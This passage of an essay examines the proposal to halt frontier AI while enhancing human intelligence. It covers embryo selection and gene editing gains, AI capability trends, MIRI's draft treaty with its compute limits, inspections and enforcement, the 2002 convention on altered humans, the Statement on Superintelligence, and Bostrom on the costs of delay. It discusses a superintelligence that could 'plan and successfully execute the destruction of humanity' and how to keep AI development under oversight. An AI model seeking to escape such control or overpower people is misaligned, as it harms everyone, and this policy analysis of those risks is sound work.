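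Other people doubt that solving the problem requires cleverer researchers. Collier notes that most safety researchers expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough that they can learn something about strong systems from experiments on weak ones. If so, ordinary researchers can learn from their mistakes. A commenter on the MIRI update estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem, and thought that more people with more varied ideas might solve it within ten years. In the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, another reader suggested that if researchers' main fault is overconfidence, better organisations might correct it more easily than better brains. Hospitals and airlines reduce overconfidence with checklists and second opinions, though it helps that they can see their failures.

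The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, makes a second argument for enhancement, which does not rely on a small team of geniuses. It applies the reversal test to existential risk. Tsvibt argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be surprising if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is doubtful while companies are racing to build superintelligence, because less intelligent engineers would take longer to build it. The argument therefore works better during a halt, and tsvibt says Yudkowsky's own proposal assumes that people have already delayed AI.

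Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who dislike human enhancement can still join them in shutting down frontier AI, and that everyone can argue later about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised. Kass and Fukuyama could support a shutdown on those terms. The offer makes political sense, but it leaves the coalition without an agreed purpose for the halt. If the bioconservatives won the later argument, the halt would continue without the enhanced humans whom Yudkowsky and Soares expect to end it.

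### Whether enhanced people could be trusted

One of the best arguments against this plan is in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He wrote that the human brain did not evolve to be modified, and that small changes in its chemistry can already cause schizophrenia. He expected the danger of insanity to grow the further an enhanced mind went beyond the natural range. He also regarded a substantially superhuman person as a global catastrophic risk, because an evil one might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He thought people could design an AI for safety from the start, which evolution had not done with humans.

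Yudkowsky and Soares now take account of this by proposing enhancement only a step or two beyond Einstein. But Einstein and their other example, the mathematician John von Neumann, were already at the edge of the natural range, so nobody has any experience with people even one step beyond them. Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how such people would behave. One thought that a very intelligent person might reason their way to new values, conclude that ordinary people could never be persuaded of them, and resort to deception. Another expected more ordinary trouble, because clever people are better at getting what they want, and people have long manipulated others to get it.

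Ordinary human motives are not much of a guarantee either. Some people would gamble every life on Earth for their own immortality, and humans run the AI companies that Yudkowsky and Soares want to close. Their plan therefore depends mostly on choosing the right people to enhance. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their page seeking scientists and funders, they say that people "seem to have a chance" of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. That falls well short of a test that would show whether someone's values had survived enhancement.

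Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a hundred is dangerous and that screening catches nine out of ten of them without rejecting anyone else. A team of 50 would then have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member, and a team of 500 about a 40 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares want a large number of enhanced researchers, so they would need an institution in which one or two dangerous members could do little harm. Banks and nuclear forces manage something like this by requiring several people to approve any important step. Limiting the harm would be harder if the dangerous member were cleverer than the people who wrote the rules.

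The check also depends on the method of enhancement. An adult volunteer has a record of how she has treated people, and her friends can compare her behaviour before and after the treatment. An embryo has no such record and no values to preserve. Parents and teachers would raise a new person, and nobody would know for fifteen or twenty years whether that person was kind. One participant in the forum discussion, whose company works on gene editing, thought editing might reduce extreme sociopathic tendencies, but said the genetics of personality are more complex than those of intelligence and would require larger samples to understand.

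This reliance on human values brings Yudkowsky and Soares closer to the bioconservatives. If Fukuyama was right that human traits are linked, and kindness is linked to intelligence, enhanced researchers might not be "pre-aligned." And Kass said that our given nature can guide us only if something in it is good, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about human motives. But they rely on human nature because it is familiar and its failures are fairly well understood, not because they regard it as sacred. They would presumably rely on an engineered mind as readily if they had equally good evidence about it.

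The plan brings back the danger that Annas and colleagues described, in a different form. A few hundred researchers would be building the one machine that could outwit and defeat a government, though none of them could do that alone. Nor would they be a new species with an interest in enslaving the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and say only that the problem is easier to solve than aligning an alien mind.

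A team of ordinary people with a reliable method of alignment could also point a superintelligence at their own goals, so this danger doesn't come mainly from enhancement. But enhancement makes it worse, because the team would be harder to supervise. The plan began from the complaint that nobody can check an AI's proposal for alignment, and governments might be no better at checking one from people far cleverer than their advisers. They would then have to lift the halt largely on trust. Enhanced researchers could reduce the problem by writing proofs that ordinary mathematicians or computers could verify, but a proof would not show whether its assumptions described the real machine.

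Annas and colleagues also feared that ordinary people would attack first. A government that learned of a rival's programme to raise such a team might well see it as preparation for conquest. An international team would be less alarming, but governments would then have to agree on whom to enhance as well as on stopping AI.

### Selecting embryos

Reliable figures for enhancement are scarce. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* opens with a summary table whose numbers are all made up, by the author's own admission. Embryo selection has the most reliable calculations. A couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the couple implants the one with the best predicted score.

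Yudkowsky and Soares's page for funders lists a 2014 paper on embryo selection by the researcher Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain from picking the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, rather than one at random, is then 7.5 points multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos exceeds the mean on average. That number is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

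The 7.5-point spread was an assumption about future genetics. If a predictor explains a share *R²* of the variation in IQ across a population, its scores have a spread of about 15 × √(*R²*/2) points among full siblings, because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among strangers. A spread of 7.5 points therefore requires a predictor that explains half of all variation. Predictors published by the early 2020s explained about a tenth. Companies selling embryo tests in 2025 claimed to do better, so the table also shows the gain for a predictor that explains a fifth.

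| Embryos to choose from | Predictor explains half (Shulman and Bostrom) | Predictor explains a fifth | Predictor explains a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 10.9 points |

Most couples get about ten embryos at best, and some of those do not survive implantation. The true gains are probably also smaller than the two right-hand columns show, because part of a predictor's success across a population comes from differences between families, such as education and wealth, which don't help anyone choose between sibling embryos. The gene-editing researcher in the forum discussion blamed poor IQ data for the weakness of current predictors, and thought access to data already collected by government biobanks could nearly double the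 expected gain from editing.

A gain of five points could make people of Einstein's ability more common, though it would not take anyone beyond him. If IQ still follows a bell curve at the one-in-a-million level, raising a group's average by five points makes people above that level about five times as common, and raising it by 11.5 points makes them more than thirty times as common. So embryo selection could serve tsvibt's aim of a more intelligent population if very large numbers of parents used it. It does little for Yudkowsky and Soares, who need people more capable than any who have lived.

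Shulman and Bostrom considered a stronger method, now usually called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again, repeating this for several generations in a laboratory before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten, but they expected diminishing returns to make the real gains smaller. The method requires working human eggs and sperm made from stem cells, and a predictor that remains accurate for combinations of genes that no living person has.

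### Editing genes and copying brains

Editing could achieve in one generation what would take selection several, because it can introduce useful variants that neither parent carries. The gene-editing researcher in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* estimated in early 2025 that current data would be enough to produce someone with an IQ between the high 100s and the low 200s, and that the technology was five to eight years away. The main obstacle was that no one had a reliable way to turn an edited stem cell into an embryo. The researcher said one promising project had stalled because it lacked $4 million for primate tests.

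The researcher's more extravagant figures are less credible. Breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, and the same change in human intelligence would add 600 IQ points. Another participant asked why intelligence should respond like a chicken's weight and not like running speed, which soon meets physical limits. A third pointed out that heavy chickens have many health problems. The researcher replied that breeders had chosen growth over health, but agreed that even an IQ of 300 would probably require changes to other parts of human nature. That concession matters because enhanced people's human nature is supposed to make them safe to trust.

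Genetic editing of embryos is already under something like a halt. In 2019, after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited twins, a group of prominent researchers proposed a worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos to make children. In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy, including the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium. Many of these scientists accept that editing embryos might one day be justified, and MIRI takes the same view of building superintelligence.

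Yudkowsky and Soares would have to argue for ending the moratorium on germline editing sooner while imposing one on AI. This is consistent, because they expect a bad superintelligence to do incomparably more harm than a bad edit. But an edited child would bear the risk for everyone else's sake, and might grow up knowing that her purpose was to solve a technical problem. Her parents could better justify the edit to her if they had wanted her to be healthy and clever for her own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares mention ethical issues in general terms and say that people must weigh them against extinction.

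Whole brain emulation, or copying a human mind into a computer, would avoid the problem of raising children. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* calls this uploading and gives it as its example of the enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares want before anyone attempts alignment.

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that emulation would come too late, because the brain scans and computing power it requires would let somebody build an AI first. Bostrom later called this kind of problem a technology coupling. At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky compares the choice to aviation and predicts that it will be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up an existing bird. A worldwide halt would remove part of this objection by forbidding anyone to build the AI, but it would not bring emulation any closer. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about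 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. A participant in the forum discussion noted that the map was not enough to reproduce what the fly's brain does.

Emulation also loses much of the appeal of enhancing humans, because an emulated person could copy herself as easily as an AI could. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement should be slow and modest, so their 2025 supplement emphasises biotechnology. Emulation would be acceptable on those terms only if someone could prevent both the emulated person and the computer's owner from copying her or running her faster.

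### Growing up while AI improves

Even if embryo editing worked perfectly, enhancing humans first would require a long halt to AI development. A reader of *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The post argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce existential risk if general AI is 40 or 50 years away. The reader found this only partly convincing, because nobody knows whether general AI is that far away.

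AI has been improving on a much shorter timescale. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the systems' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks mostly involve software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and publicly available systems now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years and a working life of 80,000 hours in about three and a half, before a child conceived today would start school.

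A trend extended that far is weak evidence, and a system that could finish a year-long programming task might still be poor at alignment research or at running a company. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact rate. If each doubling took three years, ten times as long as METR found, the horizon would still reach a working year in about 19 years, when the first enhanced children were leaving school. They would then need time to learn the subject and solve a problem that nobody before them had solved.

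Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, and that enhanced researchers would need years or decades without an AI race. In 2008, Yudkowsky refused to rely on augmented humans because that strategy would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than building AI. Enhancement is still too slow to remove that risk, so he now relies on a halt to AI development, which he thought impossible in 2008. An agreement like the one MIRI has drafted would have to last through several changes of government in every major country, while computers got cheaper and rivals continued to have reasons to leave.

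Enhancing adults would shorten the wait and make it easier to check the volunteers' characters. The page for funders links to an analysis arguing that it might be possible to edit genes in adult brain cells, and to speculation about brain-computer interfaces. These are the least developed methods, because an adult brain has already grown and a gene editor would have to reach billions of cells inside a living skull. One co-author of the editing analysis said in the forum discussion that they wrote it because they feared there would not be time for children to grow up.

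If a halt collapsed in its fifteenth year, the most promising researchers would still be teenagers. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether their plan would succeed, and they advise against relying on enhancement alone. Governments that took this advice would also pay unenhanced scientists to work on alignment during the halt, although the two do not think unenhanced people should attempt it.

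## Two proposed treaties, on altered humans and on superintelligence

A halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would almost certainly need a treaty, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of one in November 2025. Annas and colleagues had drafted a treaty against altering human beings in 2002. A transhumanist who supports the AI treaty should be able to explain why the reasoning behind it does not also justify the earlier one.

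### What the 2002 convention would ban

The draft by Annas and colleagues, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, has six articles. Countries that joined would have to outlaw starting, or trying to start, a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in an inheritable way. They would also have to supervise fertility clinics and laboratories that handle human embryos. No country could exempt itself from any of the articles when joining.

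The convention would still allow many of the enhancements that transhumanists want. Adults could take drugs, have brain implants or receive gene therapy that left their eggs and sperm unchanged. Parents could probably also choose among embryos in the way Shulman and Bostrom described, since picking an embryo does not alter its genes. Because the ban applies to pregnancies, a scientist could also clone or edit an embryo in the laboratory if national law allowed it.

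The proposed treaty on altered humans makes no exception for disease. Annas and colleagues foresaw that two people with sickle cell anaemia might call gene editing their only way to have a healthy child. They replied that the child might have other diseases anyway, and that the procedure might fail or do harm. Any child might have other diseases, though, and a reliable procedure would answer the worry about harm.

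Annas and colleagues consider enforcement perhaps the most difficult part of their treaty and leave its details to negotiators. Although they described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction, the measures they propose are mild. They want a broadly representative commission that could name and denounce violators. They also want to create two new international crimes, starting a pregnancy with a clone and starting one with a genetically altered embryo.

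### What the MIRI agreement would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles and far more technical detail. It defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An AI with that ability would count even if it would never use it. MIRI's definition is close to the threshold Bostrom set in 2005, which covered any being that could take over the planet, but it applies only to machines.

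Nobody can reliably predict a new AI's abilities before it is trained, so the drafters limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller one would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that developers had already exceeded it with between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that number of operations. People could keep using these older models, but could not give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

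The agreement also limits hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the main rule with a small secret cluster would be slow. The drafters say they might have to lower this limit to eight chips, the number in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

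A limit on computation would soon stop working if researchers kept finding better training methods. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that first took 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train would take only 10^24 three years later. Their treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Countries could not let anyone fund, teach or publish work on the prohibited list. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal, and developers of medical technology or self-driving cars could get permission to exceed the training limit.

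Some of these restrictions could affect human enhancement. The drafters want the option of restricting other routes to superintelligence, including connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Scientists would need such maps to copy a human mind into a computer, a form of enhancement that MIRI itself has favoured. A copied mind also seems to fit the agreement's definition of AI, which covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition. The agreement would not restrict gene-edited people, however capable they became.

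### Checking and enforcement

Under the MIRI agreement, countries would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor how the owners used the chips. If the agreement's governing council suspected a secret project, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could interview researchers and track where they worked, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a country could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build a superintelligence. Bostrom accepted pre-emptive strikes for a similar purpose in 2002, when he was worried about nanobots.

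The MIRI agreement is much harsher than the convention because it must work without a single failure. Its drafters point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread, and they think the world could not survive a similar lapse with superintelligence. A ban on altered children can remain useful after many lapses, since violations like the editing of the twins born in China in 2018, which broke a strong international norm, do not endanger anyone else.

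The AI agreement is also easier to check, at least for now. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 of those chips, though finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. A doctor who wanted to break the convention on altered humans would need only a clinic and a willing patient. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico.

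| | Convention on altered humans (2002) | Agreement on superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Pregnancies with cloned embryos or inheritable genetic changes | Superintelligence, training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that brings superintelligence closer |
| Still legal | Ordinary fertility treatment, enhancement of adults, probably embryo selection | Existing AI models, small training runs, AI for particular uses |
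| Burden of proof | On those who want to alter humans, who must first change the law | On developers, who need approval for runs above 10^22 operations |
| Checks | National supervision of clinics | Monitored data centres, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers |
| Response to violations | Criminal law and public denunciation | National penalties, sanctions, military force as a last resort |
| Who can amend it | No provision | The United States and China, by consensus |
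| Duration | No provision | Unlimited, with a right to withdraw on 12 months' notice |
| Condition for ending the ban | None | None in the articles, some suggestions in the accompanying report |

### Shared reasoning

Both groups of drafters rely on precaution. Annas and colleagues adopt the environmental movement's rule that anyone proposing a threatening activity must show that it is more likely to be beneficial than harmful. MIRI needs a stricter rule, because a superintelligence with a 90 percent chance of making everyone's life much better and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would pass this one. MIRI's drafters call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

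A rule that weighs the size of the possible harm would restrict superintelligence much more than gene editing, because a failed gene-editing trial would hurt only a few children. This gives a transhumanist a principled reason to support the AI agreement and reject the convention. Annas and colleagues could answer that they fear genocide, not a failed trial. The dispute then returns to whether altered people would be that dangerous.

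The drafts are most alike in who bears the burden of proof. Annas and colleagues would place it on scientists by outlawing the activity first. MIRI's drafters would treat any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each larger training run in writing. A transhumanist who accepts this for AI can no longer object in general to banning a technology until its supporters have made their case.

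They differ more on who should decide. Annas and colleagues think the United Nations is the only existing body that could decide for all humanity. MIRI's drafters argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, but they would give control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. An amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed on it. The drafters justify this by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can act quickly. That is a good reason to give the United States and China a veto each, but it does not explain why no other country should have one.

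Both groups also consider using the law on crimes against humanity. Annas and colleagues think cloning and inheritable alteration could count as such crimes because these practices can change the essence of humanity, which the group sees as the basis of human rights. In a footnote, MIRI's drafters suggest that countries consider extending the law to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence to the detriment of everyone else. The offence would be endangering people, whether or not the machine altered human nature. The convention's preamble mentions dignity several times, while the preamble to MIRI's draft mentions neither human dignity nor human nature and warns of the deaths of all people and the end of all human endeavour. On this evidence, MIRI shares the bioconservatives' argument from danger but not their argument from human essence.

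### How either ban could end

The 2002 convention has no clause on duration, review or withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The parties could still end it if they all agreed.

Annas and colleagues are slightly more flexible in the article that accompanies the draft. They concede that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile. Their call for a democratic decision by all humanity implies that humanity could decide to go ahead. They indicate who could lift the ban, but give no test for when it should be lifted.

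They doubt that cloning could ever be proven safe, but even if it were, they would reject it as a treatment for infertile men. One of their reasons is that it would make sexual reproduction optional and so change a fundamental characteristic of being human. A safety researcher who wants to wait until superintelligence is safe has no equivalent objection.

Annas and colleagues quote a better model in a footnote. In 2002, a panel of the US National Research Council recommended a legal ban on reproductive cloning, with a review of the science within five years. The panel would reconsider the ban only if a new review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue suggested that reconsidering was warranted. Annas and colleagues left both the review and the conditions out of their convention. They criticize some national laws, such as Israel's five-year ban of 1998,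 for being "mere moratoria".

MIRI's drafters intend their agreement to be temporary, but its articles are almost as permanent as the convention's. The title refers to "premature" creation and the preamble to "present conditions", yet the first article forbids superintelligence outright and the last gives the agreement unlimited duration. A country could withdraw, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips, and other countries could still attack any later attempt to build a superintelligence. The council would hold a conference every three years to review whether the agreement was achieving its purposes, but not whether it was still needed.

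The conditions for lifting the restrictions appear only in the accompanying report, where the drafters describe them as possibilities still open to debate. They suggest that alignment researchers should have been solving problems for years, and that there should be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Anyone could check whether such a project existed, but the researchers' record would be much harder to judge, because the drafters do not specify how many years it must cover or which problems count. They also give no measure of consensus. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but they do not say how far that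 figure would have to fall.

The drafters add that world leaders may want solutions to other problems first, including unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. Governments have been working on those problems for centuries, so a council that insisted on solving them first would never lift the ban. Researchers would also have to build their record mostly on weak systems. They could study the older models that exceed the training limit, but success with those might not persuade anyone about a superintelligence.

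MIRI's exit condition reasonably describes a safer world, but it is too vague for anyone to know when it has been met. Even if everyone agreed that superintelligence had become safe, the United States or China could block lifting the ban because it feared the other would benefit. The two could also lift the ban without any evidence of safety, because the articles don't require it.

The drafters could fix much of this by putting the conditions into the articles, naming a scientific body to judge them and setting a date for its first review. The cloning panel came closer to this in 2002, but its task was easier because scientists can test cloning on animals. At the time, only 3 to 5 percent of attempts in animals led to a successful pregnancy, and about a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. A regulator could wait for those figures to improve before allowing attempts in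 humans. Superintelligence has no comparable test, because success with a weaker AI may not carry over to one that could defeat us.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

MIRI's drafters present their agreement as a practical version of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build a superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures within the first weeks, and the total later passed 71,000.

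These conditions resemble those of the 2002 cloning panel, which also wanted both scientific and public judgements. The panel set a date for reviewing the science, whereas the Statement has none. MIRI's list of possible conditions includes scientific consensus but not public consent, so a government could follow MIRI's plan and still build a superintelligence that most people opposed.

Both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, but the signatories do not promise to lift it then, so people who eventually want a superintelligence can sign alongside people who never want one. The blogger thezvi, who signed, takes the statement to mean that a developer should first have to make a strong case (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*), which is what Bostrom asked of AI programmers in 2005. Thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence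 safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

Some people disliked the Statement because it set conditions for lifting the ban. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to waiting "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would have stayed silent about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised, since he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Ball's reaction makes some sense, because people can treat "never" as an expression of values, while a ban with conditions needs someone to decide which projects it covers and whether they have met the conditions.

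It is also unclear what would count as public buy-in. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an American poll, published by the institute with the Statement, in which 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show this, because someone can want regulation and also want their country to develop superintelligence first. A poll of Americans also cannot establish public buy-in in other countries.

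One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met these conditions, and suspected they were an excuse for stopping AI more or less forever. Nobody voted on the printing press or the car, but people could accept or refuse cars one purchase at a time, and they could change the rules after seeing the accidents. Someone who did not want a superintelligence would still be affected by it.

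### Religious and conservative supporters

Among the leading transhumanists, Soares backed the Statement. Thezvi reports that he would have written it differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences. Many of the best-known signatories came from outside the movement, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI.

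The comments Hardin collected from signatories suggest that they want different things. Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that he would like to reach it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that the Statement was a ban or moratorium in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Kim warned against building superintelligence without "clear and morally informed parameters" and against machines that people cannot control. He might accept superintelligence if both concerns were met.

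Moore called superintelligence dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". He was talking about machines that nobody knows how to control. He might think differently about a controllable one, though it could still be immoral or unnecessary. Mark Beall, another signatory, said that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". Sandel had complained of a similar attitude in parents who want to design their children. Beall's statement doesn't show whether he would object to a superintelligence with proper safeguards.

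None of these people rejects technology in general. Moore wants rapid progress on AI tools that cure diseases, and Kim hopes AI will relieve suffering. MIRI's exceptions for medical AI would suit them both.

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a central subject of Catholic teaching, including in a 2026 encyclical. In May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question during the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. That July, in a message Cardinal Pietro Parolin sent on his behalf to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, he called for coordinated local and global governance of AI, which MIRI's drafters could support. He added that AI cannot replicate moral discernment or the ability to form genuine relationships. A transhumanist might accept this about present systems but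 would see no reason why it must be true of every possible machine.

Fukuyama's 2004 arguments against transhumanism apply only partly to AI. Building a machine doesn't require altering the shared human essence, though a machine that claimed rights without that essence would still trouble anyone who accepted his view. Someone who accepts only his argument from ignorance could sign the Statement for the same reason as Soares.

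In 2026 the institute's campaigning began to sound more like bioconservatism. In February it launched "Protect What's Human", a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and in March it publicised "pro-human" principles from conservative, progressive and civil-society groups. A transhumanist can support AI rules under that slogan, but may want to ask whether "what's human" includes the limits transhumanists hope to overcome.

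### Agreeing on a ban for different reasons

People often support the same law for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. A pacifist can support a ban on landmines because he opposes all weapons, and a general can support it because mines also kill his own soldiers. Similarly, Soares and a signatory who considers superintelligence immoral can both support prohibiting it while nobody knows how to control it. A transhumanist can therefore sign beside a bioconservative without conceding anything about human nature.

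The signatories would agree only as long as all their reasons supported a ban. If researchers solved alignment and nearly all scientists accepted their proof, Soares would want to lift the ban, but a signatory who thought that people should not create minds greater than their own would want to keep it. The requirement for strong public buy-in would help that signatory, because the prohibition would continue if enough people opposed a safe superintelligence on religious grounds.

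The Statement lets public disapproval keep a technology illegal whatever the reasons for that disapproval, which is a larger concession than most transhumanist supporters of a halt seem to have noticed. When bioconservatives asked for bans on enhancement, Bostrom answered that individuals and parents should make those decisions. A transhumanist can defend the difference by arguing that a superintelligence would affect everyone, while an enhancement mostly affects the person who has it and their children. Annas and colleagues would say that altering the species affects everyone too. To answer them, the transhumanist has to show that the effects of enhancement on other people are too small, or too easy to correct, to justify a public veto.

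A coalition can also break up over what else to ban, as happened with cloning. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning. About 80 countries attended the first meeting in February 2002, and almost all supported such a treaty. The United States refused to support it unless it also outlawed cloning embryos for research. A ban on pregnancies was enough for those who worried about cloned children, but those who objected to destroying embryos wanted the research stopped too. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The US Congress divided in the same way. Annas and colleagues observed in 2002 that its members all agreed on outlawing reproductive cloning, but none of the bills then before the Senate became law.

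Supporters of an AI treaty could repeat this quarrel. Some religious supporters might want the treaty to cover embryo editing or to permanently deny legal personhood to machines. Transhumanists might want it to guarantee research on copying human minds, which MIRI's draft could restrict. A narrow treaty on dangerous AI that leaves those questions to other laws would probably have the best chance of keeping both groups together.

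## What waiting costs people alive today

By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age or illness. If a safe superintelligence could prevent those deaths, each year of a halt would mean about 62 million preventable deaths, and a halt long enough for gene-edited children to grow up would mean more than a billion. In 2003, Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live and found that a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile. When he considered only people already alive, in 2026, he found that they should usually wait less than ten years, if at all.

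### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by arguing that delay loses potential lives, because stars are burning their fuel in empty space and an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, every second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. The loss is greater if people can live as minds in computers. Bostrom assumes that a star could power 10^42 operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once, and each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives.

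Bostrom concludes from these figures that, on the impersonal view, almost any reduction in existential risk outweighs almost any delay in technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while a realistic delay to technology would last years or decades. Suppose a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years and would produce equal value each year. A year's delay would lose at most a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of ever reaching the stars by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, which is at least as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

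This doesn't justify waiting forever, because other dangers accumulate in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the danger of launching an AI. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

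In 2003 Bostrom had already argued that the case for putting safety before speed is weaker for someone who cares only about existing people. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Preventing it would then be very important, but on a similar scale to reducing poverty and disease. However, Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below about 1 percent. Someone who takes that chance seriously has much more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age just before the breakthrough. He concluded that such a person should put more emphasis on speed, and should weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying before the breakthrough.

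### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rejecting the common comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months.

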